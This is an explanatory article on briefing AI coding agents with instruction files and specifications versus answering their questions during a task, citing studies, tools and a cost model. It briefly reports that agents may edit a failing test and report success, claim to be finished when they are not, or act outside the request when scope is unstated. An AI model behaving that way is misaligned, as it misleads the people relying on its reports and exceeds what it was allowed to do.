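# Briefing AI agents in advance: instruction files and specifications in place of questions during the task

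## What an upfront briefing is and which questions it is meant to answer

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools (reading files, running commands, browsing). The person assigning the task can explain what they want by writing a briefing, which gives the agent context before it starts, or by answering its clarifying questions as they come up. An agent asks a clarifying question when it lacks something it needs to do the task as intended. People increasingly write long briefings so that the agent won't have to stop and ask.

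The best records of the practice come from programmers, because they often keep their briefings in public code repositories, where researchers can count them. Most of the tools and studies therefore concern coding agents, but a person who asks an agent to plan a trip or compile a report also chooses between briefing it in advance and answering its questions during the task.

### What goes into a briefing

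A model by itself only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, supplies its tools, loads its instructions and manages its context. Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google) are harnesses for programming work. All the text the model works from at a given moment has to fit into its context window, which is limited in size and holds a million tokens (word fragments) in some recent models. Instructions, conversation, file contents and command output all share that space. According to Anthropic's documentation, every Claude Code session starts with a fresh window, so an explanation typed in one session is missing from the next unless the harness loads it again.

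The system prompt is standing text written by whoever deploys the model, usually the vendor in the case of a coding tool and the business running the agent in the case of customer service. The harness loads it before the conversation starts, and it stays for the whole session. The person assigning the task has often never seen it.

An instruction file is stored in the project under a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and the people who work on the project write and maintain it. The harness loads it at the start of every session, so it stays in effect for as long as the team keeps it. Claude Code delivers its contents as a user message after the system prompt, the same way it delivers what the user types.

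A task specification states in writing what one task must achieve, its constraints, and its acceptance criteria (the checks the result must pass). The person who wants the work done writes it, or has an agent draft it and then corrects the draft. It may be two sentences in the chat or a long document that the chat message refers to, and it is not needed after the task ends. Some teams write and review the specification before the agent writes any code, which they call spec-driven development.

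Whether a briefing survives a long session depends on where it is stored. When the context window fills up, the harness replaces earlier parts of the session with a summary, which is called context compaction. Claude Code then rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk and restores it in full, but it reloads instruction files in subfolders only when the agent next opens a file there. Instructions given only in conversation may disappear, so Anthropic advises moving them into CLAUDE.md. A specification typed into the chat can be lost in the same way, whereas the agent can reopen one saved as a document.

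### When two instructions conflict

Many coding tools share the AGENTS.md file format. Its website says that when instructions conflict, the instruction file closest to the edited file takes precedence, and whatever the user explicitly asks for in the chat overrides every file. In practice, the harness mostly joins the files end to end and passes the result to the model, rather than enforcing that order itself.

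Codex joins the instruction files once per run, in the order described in OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. It starts with a personal file from the user's home directory. It then goes from the project's top folder down to the folder where the user started it, taking at most one file from each. Later text overrides earlier text only because it comes later. By default, Codex stops adding files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB. The files nearest the starting folder come last, so they would seem to be the first left out, even though they are meant to take precedence.

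Claude Code uses a similar order: the organisation's file, the user's own, then the project's files from the top directory down. But Anthropic promises less about which instructions Claude will follow. Claude Code combines the files without letting one override another, and if two contradict each other, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily".

In OpenAI's own example, the instructions Codex gets depend on where the user starts it. The user's personal file sets a general rule to run one test command, and a file in the payments folder calls for a different one. If the user starts Codex inside the payments folder, it gets both rules, with the payments rule last. If the user starts it at the top of the project and asks for a change to the payments code, it gets only the general rule, because it doesn't look for instruction files in folders below the one where it started. Claude Code would load the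 payments file as soon as it opened something in that folder, and would then have both rules in its context window.

The website's two rules don't cover the system prompt. Anthropic offers a launch option for adding an instruction there, and says that instruction files give the model context but are not enforced. For anything that must hold every time, it recommends permission settings or a hook, a small program that the harness runs at a fixed point whatever the model decides. Someone who wants an agent never to touch the live customer database shouldn't rely on an instruction file.

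### Where instruction files came from and what people put in them

Instruction files began as rule files for particular editors and assistants. Cursor read `.cursorrules`, GitHub Copilot read `copilot-instructions.md`, Windsurf read `.windsurfrules`, and Cline read `.clinerules`. Claude Code, released in February 2025, read `CLAUDE.md`. A team that used three of these tools needed three files with much the same advice.

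AGENTS.md was the attempt to agree on one name for instruction files. The Agentic AI Foundation's *AGENTS.md* page dates the first commit in the format's repository to 19 August 2025. The AGENTS.md website credits the format to a group of toolmakers that includes OpenAI's Codex, Google's Jules, Cursor, Amp and Factory, and says more than 60,000 open-source projects use it. The Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now looks after the format. Claude Code also reads AGENTS.md directly where a project has no CLAUDE.md.

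An AGENTS.md file is ordinary Markdown with no required sections. Kearns (2026), in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, gives examples of what it can specify: where the relevant code is, which commands to run, which files need special handling, and what must be true before a change counts as complete.

For *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories and sorted the contents of 332 of them by hand into 16 categories. Testing procedures appeared in 75.9% of this sample, implementation details such as coding style in 70.8%, system architecture in 68.1%, security in 14.8%, and performance in 14.5%. The researchers call the files generally long and difficult to read. The median length ranged from about 335 words for Codex to 535 for GitHub Copilot.

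Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software*, scanned 10,000 popular, mature repositories and found instruction files in only 466. They categorized the contents of AGENTS.md files by section heading. Coding conventions, contribution guidelines and project structure were the most common topics, with 50, 48 and 47 headings, and security was the least common, with six. The style of the instructions also varied widely. Some were descriptions ("This project uses the Linux Kernel Style Guideline"), and others were commands, prohibitions, rules with a reason, or rules that applied only in certain situations.

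The two studies probably differ less on upkeep than they seem to. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues found that half of their 155 AGENTS.md files had never changed since their creation, whereas Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues call such files actively maintained, with 59% to 67% modified in more than one commit. The second count appears to include the commit that created the file. If so, the comparable shares of AGENTS.md files changed after creation are about 50% and 59%. The format was also only a few months old at the time.

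Nearly all of this material is about how to work in the project, not about any particular task. An instruction file stores answers to recurring questions, and Anthropic accordingly advises people to add a line when they find themselves typing a clarification they already typed last session. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), however, found no measurable gain in correctness from generic files in three Python repositories. Security instructions are rare, even though an agent cannot answer a question like "who is allowed to see this?" from a style guide.

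### How an agent asks, and why people would rather it did not

An agent can always ask a question in the chat and end its turn. Current harnesses also give it a tool for asking. In Claude Code, the tool is called AskUserQuestion and takes one to four questions, each with two to four suggested answers. The application can also let the user type a different answer. According to Anthropic, the agent then waits for the answer, indefinitely if necessary. Such questions are most common in plan mode, where the agent explores the project and proposes a plan before editing anything. Gemini CLI has an equivalent tool, which Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* presents as an alternative to guessing what the user meant.

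A briefing is meant to supply in advance the information an agent would otherwise get by asking clarifying questions, such as "Which database do you want?" Although Claude Code sends permission requests to the user through the same channel, they are different because the agent is seeking approval for an action, as in "May I delete this folder?"

Codex also has a tool of this kind, and its users have argued about when the agent should be able to use it. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Let a Codex skill raise a modal*, one user complained that the question dialog worked only in plan mode, and gave an example of the problem. A test checks that an order totals $42, but the code now produces $46.20. Either the code is broken or the test is out of date, and the user knows which. An agent that can't easily ask may edit the test and report success.

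More recent experimental versions of Codex try to make questions less disruptive. According to a third-party account, *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026), a question stays in a corner of the screen while the agent continues with the rest of the work. The feature had not reached a stable release by early September 2026. For automated runs, the same account suggests removing the question tool and telling the agent in AGENTS.md to choose the most conservative interpretation and leave a note.

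The reason for that suggestion is that nobody is there to answer questions during an automated run. A person who starts an agent at six in the evening and finds the next morning that it stopped to ask a question at five past six has lost a night of work. Questions are also a problem when many agents run in parallel. Ten agents with three questions each interrupt one person thirty times, and each time that person has to recall what the agent was doing. Subagents, which a main agent starts to handle part of a job, can't use Claude Code's question tool.

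*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for removing information from tasks in a controlled way, groups the drawbacks of asking into interruption, latency and trust. The person has to switch attention, the work may stop until they reply, and they lose confidence in an agent that asks too much. On this account, an agent should ask when the value of the answer outweighs these drawbacks. This is hard to apply because the agent has to judge the value of an answer it doesn't have.

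### Four kinds of missing information

An instruction is underspecified if it leaves out something the right result depends on. Pu and colleagues studied 33 office tasks in a simulated software company and identified four kinds of omission that made agents fail or diverge from one another.

| Kind | What the agent lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary." For whom, and how long? |
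| Input | Which data, file, system or tool to use | "Use the latest dataset." Which one, and where is it? |
| Constraint | The rules, limits or thresholds that apply | "Book a reasonable flight." What is the budget? |
| Context | Background knowledge needed to read the request correctly | "Send the report to the team." Which team? |

The lines between these kinds of information are not sharp, and other researchers draw them differently. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses three kinds, counts inputs as context, and reserves "constraint" for permissions, approvals and things the agent must leave intact. It also separates ambiguous information from missing information. In one of its tasks, a sales report, the full version names the authoritative source of the figures. The ambiguous version refers only to the available sources, and a third version omits both the guidance on sources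 and the instructions for submitting the report.

It matters whether a briefing leaves out the goal or the constraints, because the two omissions cause different failures. Huang and colleagues ran 48 tasks with five models in four harnesses. When the goal was unclear or absent, the rate at which agents completed the work fell by 57.2 percentage points compared with the full instructions. When constraints were unclear or absent, it fell by only 2.1 points, but the rate at which agents respected the constraints fell by 73 points. That last figure calls for some caution because the scoring held agents to rules nobody had told them, though the same happens when a real user forgets to mention a rule. A missing goal tends to be noticed because the work doesn't get done, while a missing constraint can leave finished work that looks fine.

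It is less clear whether a vague instruction is better than none. Huang and colleagues found that missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, whichever kind of information was affected. Pu and colleagues, in a single-model comparison, noticed that a vague phrase such as "the file" could be especially harmful because agents confidently made wrong assumptions, whereas a gap might have prompted them to ask. Agents in the *AM-Bench* runs got no reply when they asked, so noticing a gap helped them little, which may explain some of the difference between the two findings.

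### An example: "add an export of quarterly sales"

Suppose a company sells goods through its own web application, and its sales manager tells a coding agent to "add an export of quarterly sales". This ordinary request leaves at least five points open.

- Fiscal or calendar quarters? This is missing context. If the company's financial year starts in April, its accountants call April to June the first quarter, and a newcomer would not. The fact holds for every task, so an instruction file is the right place for it. The agent might also work it out from the code behind an existing report.
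- Which file format? This is part of the goal, and the project itself can probably settle it. If the application already exports invoices and stock lists as CSV files (plain-text tables), one more CSV file is a safe choice. If this is the first export it has ever had, someone needs to name a format.
- Who may download it? This is a constraint. The project will contain a list of user roles, but the list doesn't show which of them should get this file. The sales manager presumably has someone in mind, so one line in the task specification would do.
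- Do customer names appear in it? Here, too, a constraint is missing, and only a person can supply it. The names are in the database and no technical obstacle keeps them out of the export. Whether they belong in a spreadsheet that people will email to each other is a question of privacy, perhaps of contract, and in this company nobody has considered it yet.
- Where is the file stored? In the scheme of Pu and colleagues this counts as input, which covers locations and systems as well as data. An instruction file could contain a standing rule, for instance that generated files go into private storage and expire after thirty days. Failing that, the agent can look at where the project puts its other files.

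In principle, a task specification could contain all five answers. But it can only record decisions that someone has made, and the sales manager may not be the right person to decide about customer names. Where the other answers come from can also vary. If a project has two storage areas, one of them public, the project no longer determines where the file should go.

An agent that meets one of these gaps has more options than asking or guessing. *AgentHabit* (2026), a classification of how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes between agents that ask and wait, those that carry on while they ask, those that make an assumption and flag it, those that make one without flagging it, and those that leave out the affected part. If the agent notes that the export uses calendar quarters, the sales manager can read the note and correct the assumption in a minute. Without the note, the mistake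 may go unnoticed until somebody compares the file with the published accounts.

People who work with agents disagree about how many such points a briefing can settle and how many will still need a question or a sensible guess during the task. They also disagree about whether it is fair to judge an agent by tests that give it no briefing and nobody to ask.

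## The case for writing the specification first

People who practise spec-driven development believe a briefing can settle most of these points if someone writes it out properly and someone reads it before the agent starts coding. Software engineers have argued for about fifty years that the specification should come first, but specifications took a lot of work to write and soon went out of date, so most projects did without them. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) attributes the idea's return to AI agents, which can work from ordinary prose without a formal notation and can help draft the document in minutes. The researchers found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, 92% of them added in 2026.

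Tools for this way of working include GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro, Fission AI's OpenSpec and Tessl. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, looked at three of them and found that the definition of "spec-driven development" was still changing. The tools differ mainly in what happens to the specification once the code exists. Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, uses "spec-first" for teams that may throw the specification away, "spec-anchored" for teams that update it whenever the software's behaviour changes, and "spec-as-source" for teams that edit only the specification and have a machine regenerate the code from it. Tessl aims to regenerate the code. Kiro keeps one up-to-date specification per feature, OpenSpec keeps a current description of each part of the system plus a record of every change, and Spec Kit leaves the choice to the team.

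### What a specification is supposed to achieve

The main argument for writing the specification first is that it moves the questions to the start. If someone asks a colleague to make a database query "fast", the colleague will probably ask how fast, and with how much data. An agent may instead pick an answer and return code that appears to meet the request, according to Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), who give this example in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*. One developer they interviewed described the agent as "making a decision even if I don't". Another recalled having to redo large subsystems because nobody had stated the constraints.

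In Piskala's example, the request "Add photo sharing to my app" leaves the agent to choose the image format, size limit, storage and permissions. The specified version takes four sentences: users can upload JPEG or PNG files of up to 10 MB, the files go to a named storage service, only the uploader can delete them, and the app shrinks them to 1,024 pixels. The person can check all these choices together before any code depends on them.

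Some advocates value writing a specification just as much for how it helps the author. A tool maker told Agarwal and colleagues that it "clarifies the objective even to yourself". Another discovers decisions that are still open by reading the agent's draft and asking "is that what I want?"

A written specification can also serve many agents and sessions. Microsoft (2026) argues that if requirements exist only in prompts, a team gets fast output but no durable source of truth, and different people and tools end up working from different assumptions. One of the tool makers wanted to keep agents from starting "from zero every time". If the file states which month the financial year starts in, ten agents can read it there instead of each asking. Colleagues can read the file too. A product owner at one company said they could finally see what the developers were doing.

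A specification also gives people something to check the work against. An agent may say it has finished when it hasn't, and if the request was vague, nobody has grounds to contradict it. Claudino and colleagues quote a more precise requirement from a network-monitoring project: operators must receive results within five seconds on networks of up to 500 devices. A developer can turn that into an automatic test. InfoQ's *Spec Driven Development* goes much further and proposes treating the code as disposable, with automatic checks that reject any departure from the specification.

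Writing the specification first appeals to teams because agents now write code faster than people can review it. Brandt's *An Introduction to Spec-Driven Development* cites June 2025 data from the analytics company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Individual developers completed 21% more tasks, but the time spent reviewing code changes rose by 91%. If reviewers could approve two pages of requirements and leave the rest to tests, they would save much of that time. Some tool makers say this already works for them.

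### Spec Kit, step by step

Spec Kit gives developers commands to run inside a coding agent. Each phase produces a Markdown file, which GitHub describes as structured context for the next phase in place of ad-hoc prompts. The current edition of GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* lists two paths. The short path, for smaller features, runs specify, plan, tasks, implement and converge. The full path, for production features, begins with a constitution and adds clarify, checklist and analyze as quality gates. The guide's May 2026 edition explains what the gates are for and puts them in the order below.

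Here is how the full path might deal with the request to "add an export of quarterly sales".

1. **Constitution.** The team writes down its standing principles once per project. Two of the five open points fit here, the use of financial quarters and the storage of generated files, though an instruction file would do as well.
2. **Specify.** The user describes what they want and why, without technical details, and the agent drafts the full specification. If the sales manager mentions that the accountants will open the file in a spreadsheet, the agent can propose CSV. If the manager says nothing about who may download it, the draft will either leave the point open or contain the agent's own answer.
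3. **Clarify.** This step is meant to remove ambiguity before planning starts. The agent could ask which roles may download the file and whether it should list customer names. The manager can answer one question and pass the other to whoever handles privacy.
4. **Checklist.** The agent checks the quality of the requirements themselves. "Authorised staff can download the export" should fail, because nobody can tell from it who is authorised.
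5. **Plan.** The developer gives the technical direction and the agent works out a design. It might reuse the code behind the invoice export and name the private storage area.
6. **Tasks.** The agent breaks the plan into pieces of work: the database query, the file, the permission check, the expiry date, the tests.
7. **Analyze.** The agent compares the specification, the plan and the task list. If the specification restricts downloads but no task adds a permission check, somebody can still correct this cheaply.
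8. **Implement.** The agent works through the tasks. GitHub suggests repeating the analysis afterwards as an extra review, and has since added the converge command at the end.

All five points now have answers before coding starts. But the question of customer names came up only because of the clarify step, which the short path leaves out. A quarterly export looks like a smaller feature, so a busy team would probably choose the short path, and the question would then come up only if the manager or the agent happened to think of it.

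### The interview before the task

A developer can also have the agent ask the questions first and write the specification from the answers. This suits people who would not think to list download permissions but can answer at once when asked about them.

Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, describe a specification-first workflow for Claude Code. The agent interviews the user with one question per message, then records a decision, the alternatives the user rejected, the consequences, and an observable sign that should prompt the user to reconsider. A specification, a plan and a task list follow, and the user has to approve each one. A fresh subagent then carries out each task, seeing only the task, the list of files it may change and a fixed paragraph about scope.

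The advantage of starting fresh is that the new agent doesn't carry a long conversation full of abandoned ideas in its context window. Starting fresh also tests whether the file is complete. If the sales manager says during the interview that the export should show totals by region, and the agent forgets to write this down, an agent continuing the same session might still get it right, but a new agent has no way to know. Abdo and Brom's instructions tell the subagent to stop whenever it is in doubt, so the user may still have to answer questions later.

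An interview can cover only the gaps that the agent notices. Claudino and colleagues cite research in which agents often failed to recognise that information was missing. After a thorough interview about file formats, a manager may well assume that the agent would have asked about privacy if it mattered.

### How good is the evidence?

Most evidence for the benefits comes from developers describing their own work. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development. They also analysed 99 Reddit posts and comments and the specifications in 266 active and popular repositories. Most practitioners thought that with specifications, agents were more reliable, needed less rework and could do longer tasks with less supervision. But the models had improved over the same period, and the practitioners couldn't separate the two effects. One concluded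 that the gain "has largely to do with models becoming so much better". The interviewees had also volunteered, so they are likely to be more engaged with the method than most developers.

The least favorable account came from a team on Reddit that had used specifications for months and compared them with direct prompting. Runs with specifications typically used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long, and the team "couldn't prove it improved the code".

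Claudino and colleagues looked for a link between the quality of specifications and the quality of software. They scored the specifications and plans in 114 open-source repositories on ten qualities, such as whether the requirements were unambiguous and verifiable. The median share of commits that fixed bugs was 11.8% in the top third of repositories by score and 20.4% in the bottom third.

The comparison doesn't show that good specifications nearly halve the number of bugs. The top repositories had a median of 12.5 contributors and the bottom ones had three, and a larger team may have more people both to write documents and to catch errors. The middle third had a rate of 20.0%, almost the same as the bottom, which is odd if each improvement in the specification prevents some bugs. The researchers identified bug fixes by the opening words of commit messages, so a team's labelling habits affect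 its score. An automatic code checker found similar numbers of bugs per thousand lines in the top and bottom groups (0.235 and 0.248), although complexity was about 15% lower in the top group. The researchers call these associations hypothesis-generating. Every repository in the sample used specifications, so the comparison doesn't show whether writing one is better than writing none.

Abdo and Brom have more detailed records but far fewer cases. They examined the logs of nine pieces of work in seven projects, all of which they had run themselves. The work included books as well as software. A reviewing agent checked each document against a fixed list of defects. In the four projects with surviving reports, its first review found a blocking defect in 15 of 20 documents. First drafts of specifications and plans therefore probably need correcting quite often, if the reviewing agent's judgement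 is reliable. The study had no control condition, so it can't show whether the work would have gone worse with a plain prompt.

### Where "up to 50% fewer errors" comes from

Piskala makes a much stronger claim, that errors fell by up to 50% in controlled studies when people refined the specifications. The paper cites two articles for this, but neither contains such a study or the figure.

The InfoQ article is an argument about software architecture, based partly on first-hand experience. It describes how specifications could govern a system and discusses the drawbacks openly, but it reports no experiment or error rate. Red Hat's *How spec-driven development improves AI coding quality* (2025) sets a goal of at least 95% accuracy in implementing a specification at the first attempt, but this is a target rather than a measured result. Its author invites readers to time the two approaches. An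 effect as large as 50% may exist, but these sources don't support the claim.

A proper test would give agents the same tasks with and without a specification. Agarwal and colleagues review earlier evidence and report no such trial. They mention an analysis of 88,052 pull requests (proposed code changes) that inferred the use of specifications from signs such as links to design documents. They also mention a few small studies, including one of a course with 14 students.

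They also propose an experiment with three conditions: the developer writes a specification and the agent receives it, the developer writes one but the agent never sees it, or nobody writes one. The second condition tests whether the benefit comes mostly from the developer working out what they want. If it does, fifteen minutes of thinking followed by a good prompt might do nearly as well as a chain of documents.

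Some experimental evidence supports one part of a specification, the statement of the task's limits. Abdo and Brom cite a pilot by Qu and colleagues, which ran the model GLM-4.6 in Claude Code on 76 paired scenarios. When the prompt ended with a statement of what was authorised and what was out of scope, the agent never acted outside the request. When the researchers removed only that statement, the agent acted outside the request in 17.1% of runs. This fits the *AM-Bench* finding that agents tend to break constraints nobody has told them about. The pilot supports including such a statement, which takes a few lines, but provides little evidence about the value of the other documents.

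### Why detailed specifications go out of date

Tool makers mostly advise people to specify what the software should do and to keep implementation detail in a separate plan, but their users tend to ignore this. Agarwal and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 documents from their repository sample and estimated that 77.6% of the specifications contained implementation detail. Users added it where they expected the agent to do badly, or where the agent needed knowledge it couldn't infer, such as how an internal system reports errors.

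Three quarters of the specifications with such detail named particular classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions, which developers often change without changing what the software does. For example, the specification for a sales export might require a component called InvoiceExporter. If a developer renames the component six months later, the export still works but the specification is wrong, and the next agent to read it may look for a component that no longer exists. A requirement that only finance staff may download the file, by contrast, stays true until the company changes its policy.

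This is a plausible argument more than a measured result. Agarwal and colleagues didn't count outdated specifications, and they point out that commit histories can't reveal them, but many of their interviewees described the problem. It is different from an agent disobeying the specification. If a specification sets a session limit of 30 minutes and the code uses 60, the agent may have disobeyed it, or the team may have later decided on 60 without updating the specification. An automatic check can find the mismatch in either case, but a person has to decide whether to correct the code or the specification.

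The researchers recommend keeping the intended behaviour in a specification that the team maintains and marking implementation sections as applying only to the current change. That would limit the damage, but a specification that helps an agent today may need trimming before it is fit to keep.

### Someone has to read it

The whole case depends on review. A specification that nobody reads can't catch a misunderstanding, and Agarwal and colleagues found that most tool users read their specifications only partially or handed the job to another agent. Several found long agent-written documents tiring. One complained that 80% of the tokens went into making a plan. In the repositories, 98.3% of the specification files with a recorded history had a single author, and bots had written 68.5% of the comments on particular lines. (People may of course have discussed the documents elsewhere.)

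Skipping the review is risky because the same agent often writes the specification, the code and the tests. If it wrongly decides that "quarterly" means calendar quarters, it will write that into the specification, build the export to match and write tests that confirm it. The tests will then pass, and the accountants will be the first to notice the mistake.

The people who read every specification in full tended to work in organisations where product managers and senior engineers reviewed them together. Someone working alone is unlikely to keep that up. One tool maker argued that people need only read the problem statement, the main decisions and the acceptance criteria. Most practitioners who set or checked the acceptance criteria, or reviewed the agent's tests, didn't mention verification as a challenge. This is only an association among a few interviewees. Still, the tool maker's advice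 is easy to follow, and for the sales export it would mean reading perhaps ten lines.

Even that may be too much for small jobs. Most practitioners skipped the method for bug fixes and one-off scripts, and one pointed out that an urgent repair to a live system leaves no time for it. Piskala, who otherwise advocates the method, also advises against it for throwaway prototypes and for exploratory work, where writing a specification too early gets in the way of learning.

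### Is this waterfall planning again?

In the waterfall model, a team finishes the requirements, then the design, then the code, and finds out late whether the requirements were any good. Critics see the same mistake in spec-driven development. In *Spec-Driven Development Is Back. But Not How You Think*, Terhorst-North and Adzic think that attempts to go from specification to finished product in one shot are doomed. They compare these attempts to CASE tools and model-driven architecture, earlier efforts to generate software from formal models that sold well to large companies but disappointed in practice. They recommend short feedback loops in which people keep control of the domain knowledge.

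The makers of these tools would say that they don't propose doing everything in one pass. GitHub's *What is Spec-Driven Development?* lists "multi-step refinement" among its principles. Waterfall projects also spent months on requirements, while an agent can redraft a specification in minutes, so changing one's mind takes much less work. The specifications also tend to be short. In a sample of 257 repositories, Agarwal and colleagues found a median of 19 specifications per repository, with about 670 words each, excluding OpenSpec's records of past changes. That looks more like one document per change than a master plan.

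It is harder to establish whether people revise their specifications. About four fifths of the files in the repository sample had only one recorded commit, but this overstates how rarely people edit them, because moving a file drops its earlier history, and OpenSpec moves files automatically after every change. Interviewees said that they refined specifications as the work showed them what they needed, and some built a prototype first because they had only a vague idea. This counters the charge of waterfall planning, but it also means that some questions come up only after work has begun.

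### When the agent writes the specification

All of this assumes that the specification contains the user's decisions, but agents write most specifications. In Spec Kit, the user normally provides a high-level prompt and the coding agent generates the full specification, according to GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025).

In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) studied 18 pairs of students who had only one week to build an application with agents. The rules required a specification for each part before its code. The students delivered 277 specifications. Commits attributed to agents had added 69% of them, and the students declared only three as handwritten. The recorded sessions contained 27 prompts asking an agent to write a specification. The median prompt had 120 words, and the shortest was "you can write the spec".

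The specifications from agents looked better than the rest. Their median length was 677 words, and 91% contained acceptance criteria, a higher share than among specifications of undeclared origin. But someone who types four words hasn't made the decisions that fill a document of that length. Earlier messages may have supplied some, and the agent could read others from the project, but it had to invent the rest. Only a third of the students who answered a survey agreed that the specification was truly theirs.

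The students had unusual reasons to cut corners, since the assignment also demanded 100,000 lines of code. Professionals who depend on the software should take more care, but a short prompt creates the same problem for anyone. If the sales manager writes "you can write the spec", the agent may well guess that the export should include customer names and list that as a requirement. The agent might have flagged this guess in the chat, but in the specification it looks just like the manager's real requirements, and any later agent will treat it as an instruction.

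An advocate can fairly reply that a written guess is better than one hidden in the code, because the manager can find it by reading a page. That holds if the manager reads the page and the agent has marked which parts it made up. Some of the better specifications that Claudino and colleagues studied come close to this, with a "needs clarification" label on every open decision. Pinto and colleagues suggest two remedies for the classroom that would also work in an office: people write the first draft themselves before an agent edits it, or the agent writes the draft and people record what they changed and why.

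## The case that some questions arise only during the work

A "needs clarification" label can only mark a question that somebody has already thought of. Suppose the sales manager has settled all five open points about the quarterly export, and the agent then starts work and finds a table of refunds in the database. One customer bought a chair in March and got the money back in April. Should the export subtract the refund from March's quarter, subtract it from April's, or leave out the sale? The accountants may have a rule for this, or the company may never have needed one. Either way, the sales manager had no reason to think about refunds until the agent opened that table.

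People who want agents to be able to ask questions during a task think these questions are normal and that better briefing will never remove them all.

### Why contracts have gaps

Economists have studied a similar problem in agreements between people. They call a contract incomplete if it doesn't state what each side must do in every circumstance that could arise. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1988) models a buyer and a seller who agree on a trade before they know what the goods will cost to make or how much the buyer will value them. Describing every possible circumstance clearly enough for a court would cost too much, so the buyer and seller sign a simpler contract and renegotiate when they know more. This is sensible because it takes effort to think of circumstances, agree on what should happen in each, and write it down, and most of the circumstances never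 occur.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, extended the argument to AI by treating the objective that designers give an AI system as a contract, which they expect to be incomplete for the same reasons. One of their examples is a robot whose designers reward it for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way and the reward doesn't account for vases, the robot may knock it over. A human worker would walk around it, although no employment contract mentions vases either, because law and social norms supply the missing term.

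The comparison is imperfect because each side in Hart and Moore's model may use the renegotiation to demand a better price, and an agent asking about refunds has no such motive. The difficulty of foreseeing everything applies in both cases, but the theory doesn't show that asking is the best way to fill a gap. The worker in the example doesn't ask about the vase, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mainly want AI systems that can work out what a contract implies.

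### When the specification turns into the program

An author could try to avoid questions by writing a longer specification. For the export, it might state that refunds count in the quarter of the original sale. That rule leaves open what to do if the customer returns only half of the order, or if the refund comes after the company has published its accounts for that quarter. It also leaves open whether to convert a payment in dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the sale or the day of the refund.

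Each answer adds a condition to the specification. After a few pages, the specification lists the cases and the result for each, as the code must. The author has then more or less programmed the export in English, and lost much of the time that delegating it to an agent should have saved. English is also awkward for this purpose, because no compiler checks whether one page contradicts another.

Advocates of specifications can answer that nobody needs to settle every detail, because most details have several acceptable answers. The sales manager, for example, doesn't care what the agent calls its variables. The advocates are right about this, so the disagreement is only about points where the answer matters and the agent may get it wrong. For those points, it's worth comparing the effort of briefing the agent, the effort of answering its questions, and the harm a wrong guess could do.

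### A small cost model

The numbers in this example are invented and only show how the time spent on briefing, answering questions and fixing wrong guesses compares. One open point has a 20% chance of mattering to the task. Writing the answer into the briefing takes three minutes, whether or not the point matters. Answering a question about it takes eleven minutes, including the interruption. If the agent guesses instead, it is right 70% of the time, and a wrong guess takes an hour to find and fix.

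| Approach | Calculation | Expected cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Write it in the briefing | 3 | 3.0 |
| Let the agent ask | 0.2 × 11 | 2.2 |
| Let the agent guess | 0.2 × 0.3 × 60 | 3.6 |

Asking takes the least time here because the person deals only with points that matter, while someone writing a briefing also covers the four out of five points that don't matter.

This assumes that the agent notices every gap. If it notices only 30% of them and guesses at the rest, asking takes 0.2 × (0.3 × 11 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 60) = 3.18 minutes, slightly longer than briefing. With these numbers, asking is faster than briefing only if the agent notices more than about 43% of the gaps. If the agent notices every gap but also asks one useless question for each useful one, at eleven minutes each, asking takes 4.4 minutes and becomes the slowest approach.

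Briefing takes less time per task when the text is reusable. A rule about financial quarters that serves three tasks adds one minute to each, less than half the time asking takes. Briefing also works well when a mistake would be serious. If a wrong guess wastes ten hours instead of one, perhaps because customer names reached the wrong people, guessing wastes 36 minutes on average. Asking then takes less time on average than a three-minute briefing only if the agent notices about 98% of the gaps.

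The model leaves out the main difficulty, which is that the author has to think of a point before writing it down. A manager who doesn't know the refunds question exists can't settle it with three minutes of writing. It therefore makes sense to write down whatever is likely to matter, will come up again or could do serious damage, and to leave other points for the agent to ask about. How reliable this is depends on how many gaps agents notice.

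### Gaps that appear when the agent looks around

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this on 300 tasks in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Half came from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of real changes to large code repositories, and half from BIRD, in which the agent turns a plain-English question into a database query. Trained annotators planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in all. About 42% of the gaps were missing information, 36% ambiguous requests and 22% contradictions. One database task, for example, is to count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines how short a quick stop is.

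The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions. A language model compared each question with the list of planted gaps. If the question was specific enough to match a gap, the agent got the missing information. Otherwise, it got the reply "irrelevant question".

The researchers wanted gaps that appear only as the agent explores. They checked this with one model, Claude Opus 4.6, on the database tasks. The model asked about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, run queries and look up business definitions, compared with 11% when it had only the task description and the question tool. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which were often visible in the description.

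This suggests that an interview held before the agent has seen the project will miss a good deal, though it would still catch gaps in the wording of the request. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous programming problems, the request uses the word "organize". The model GPT-5 Coder asked, without needing to explore anything, whether that meant sorting the list and in which order.

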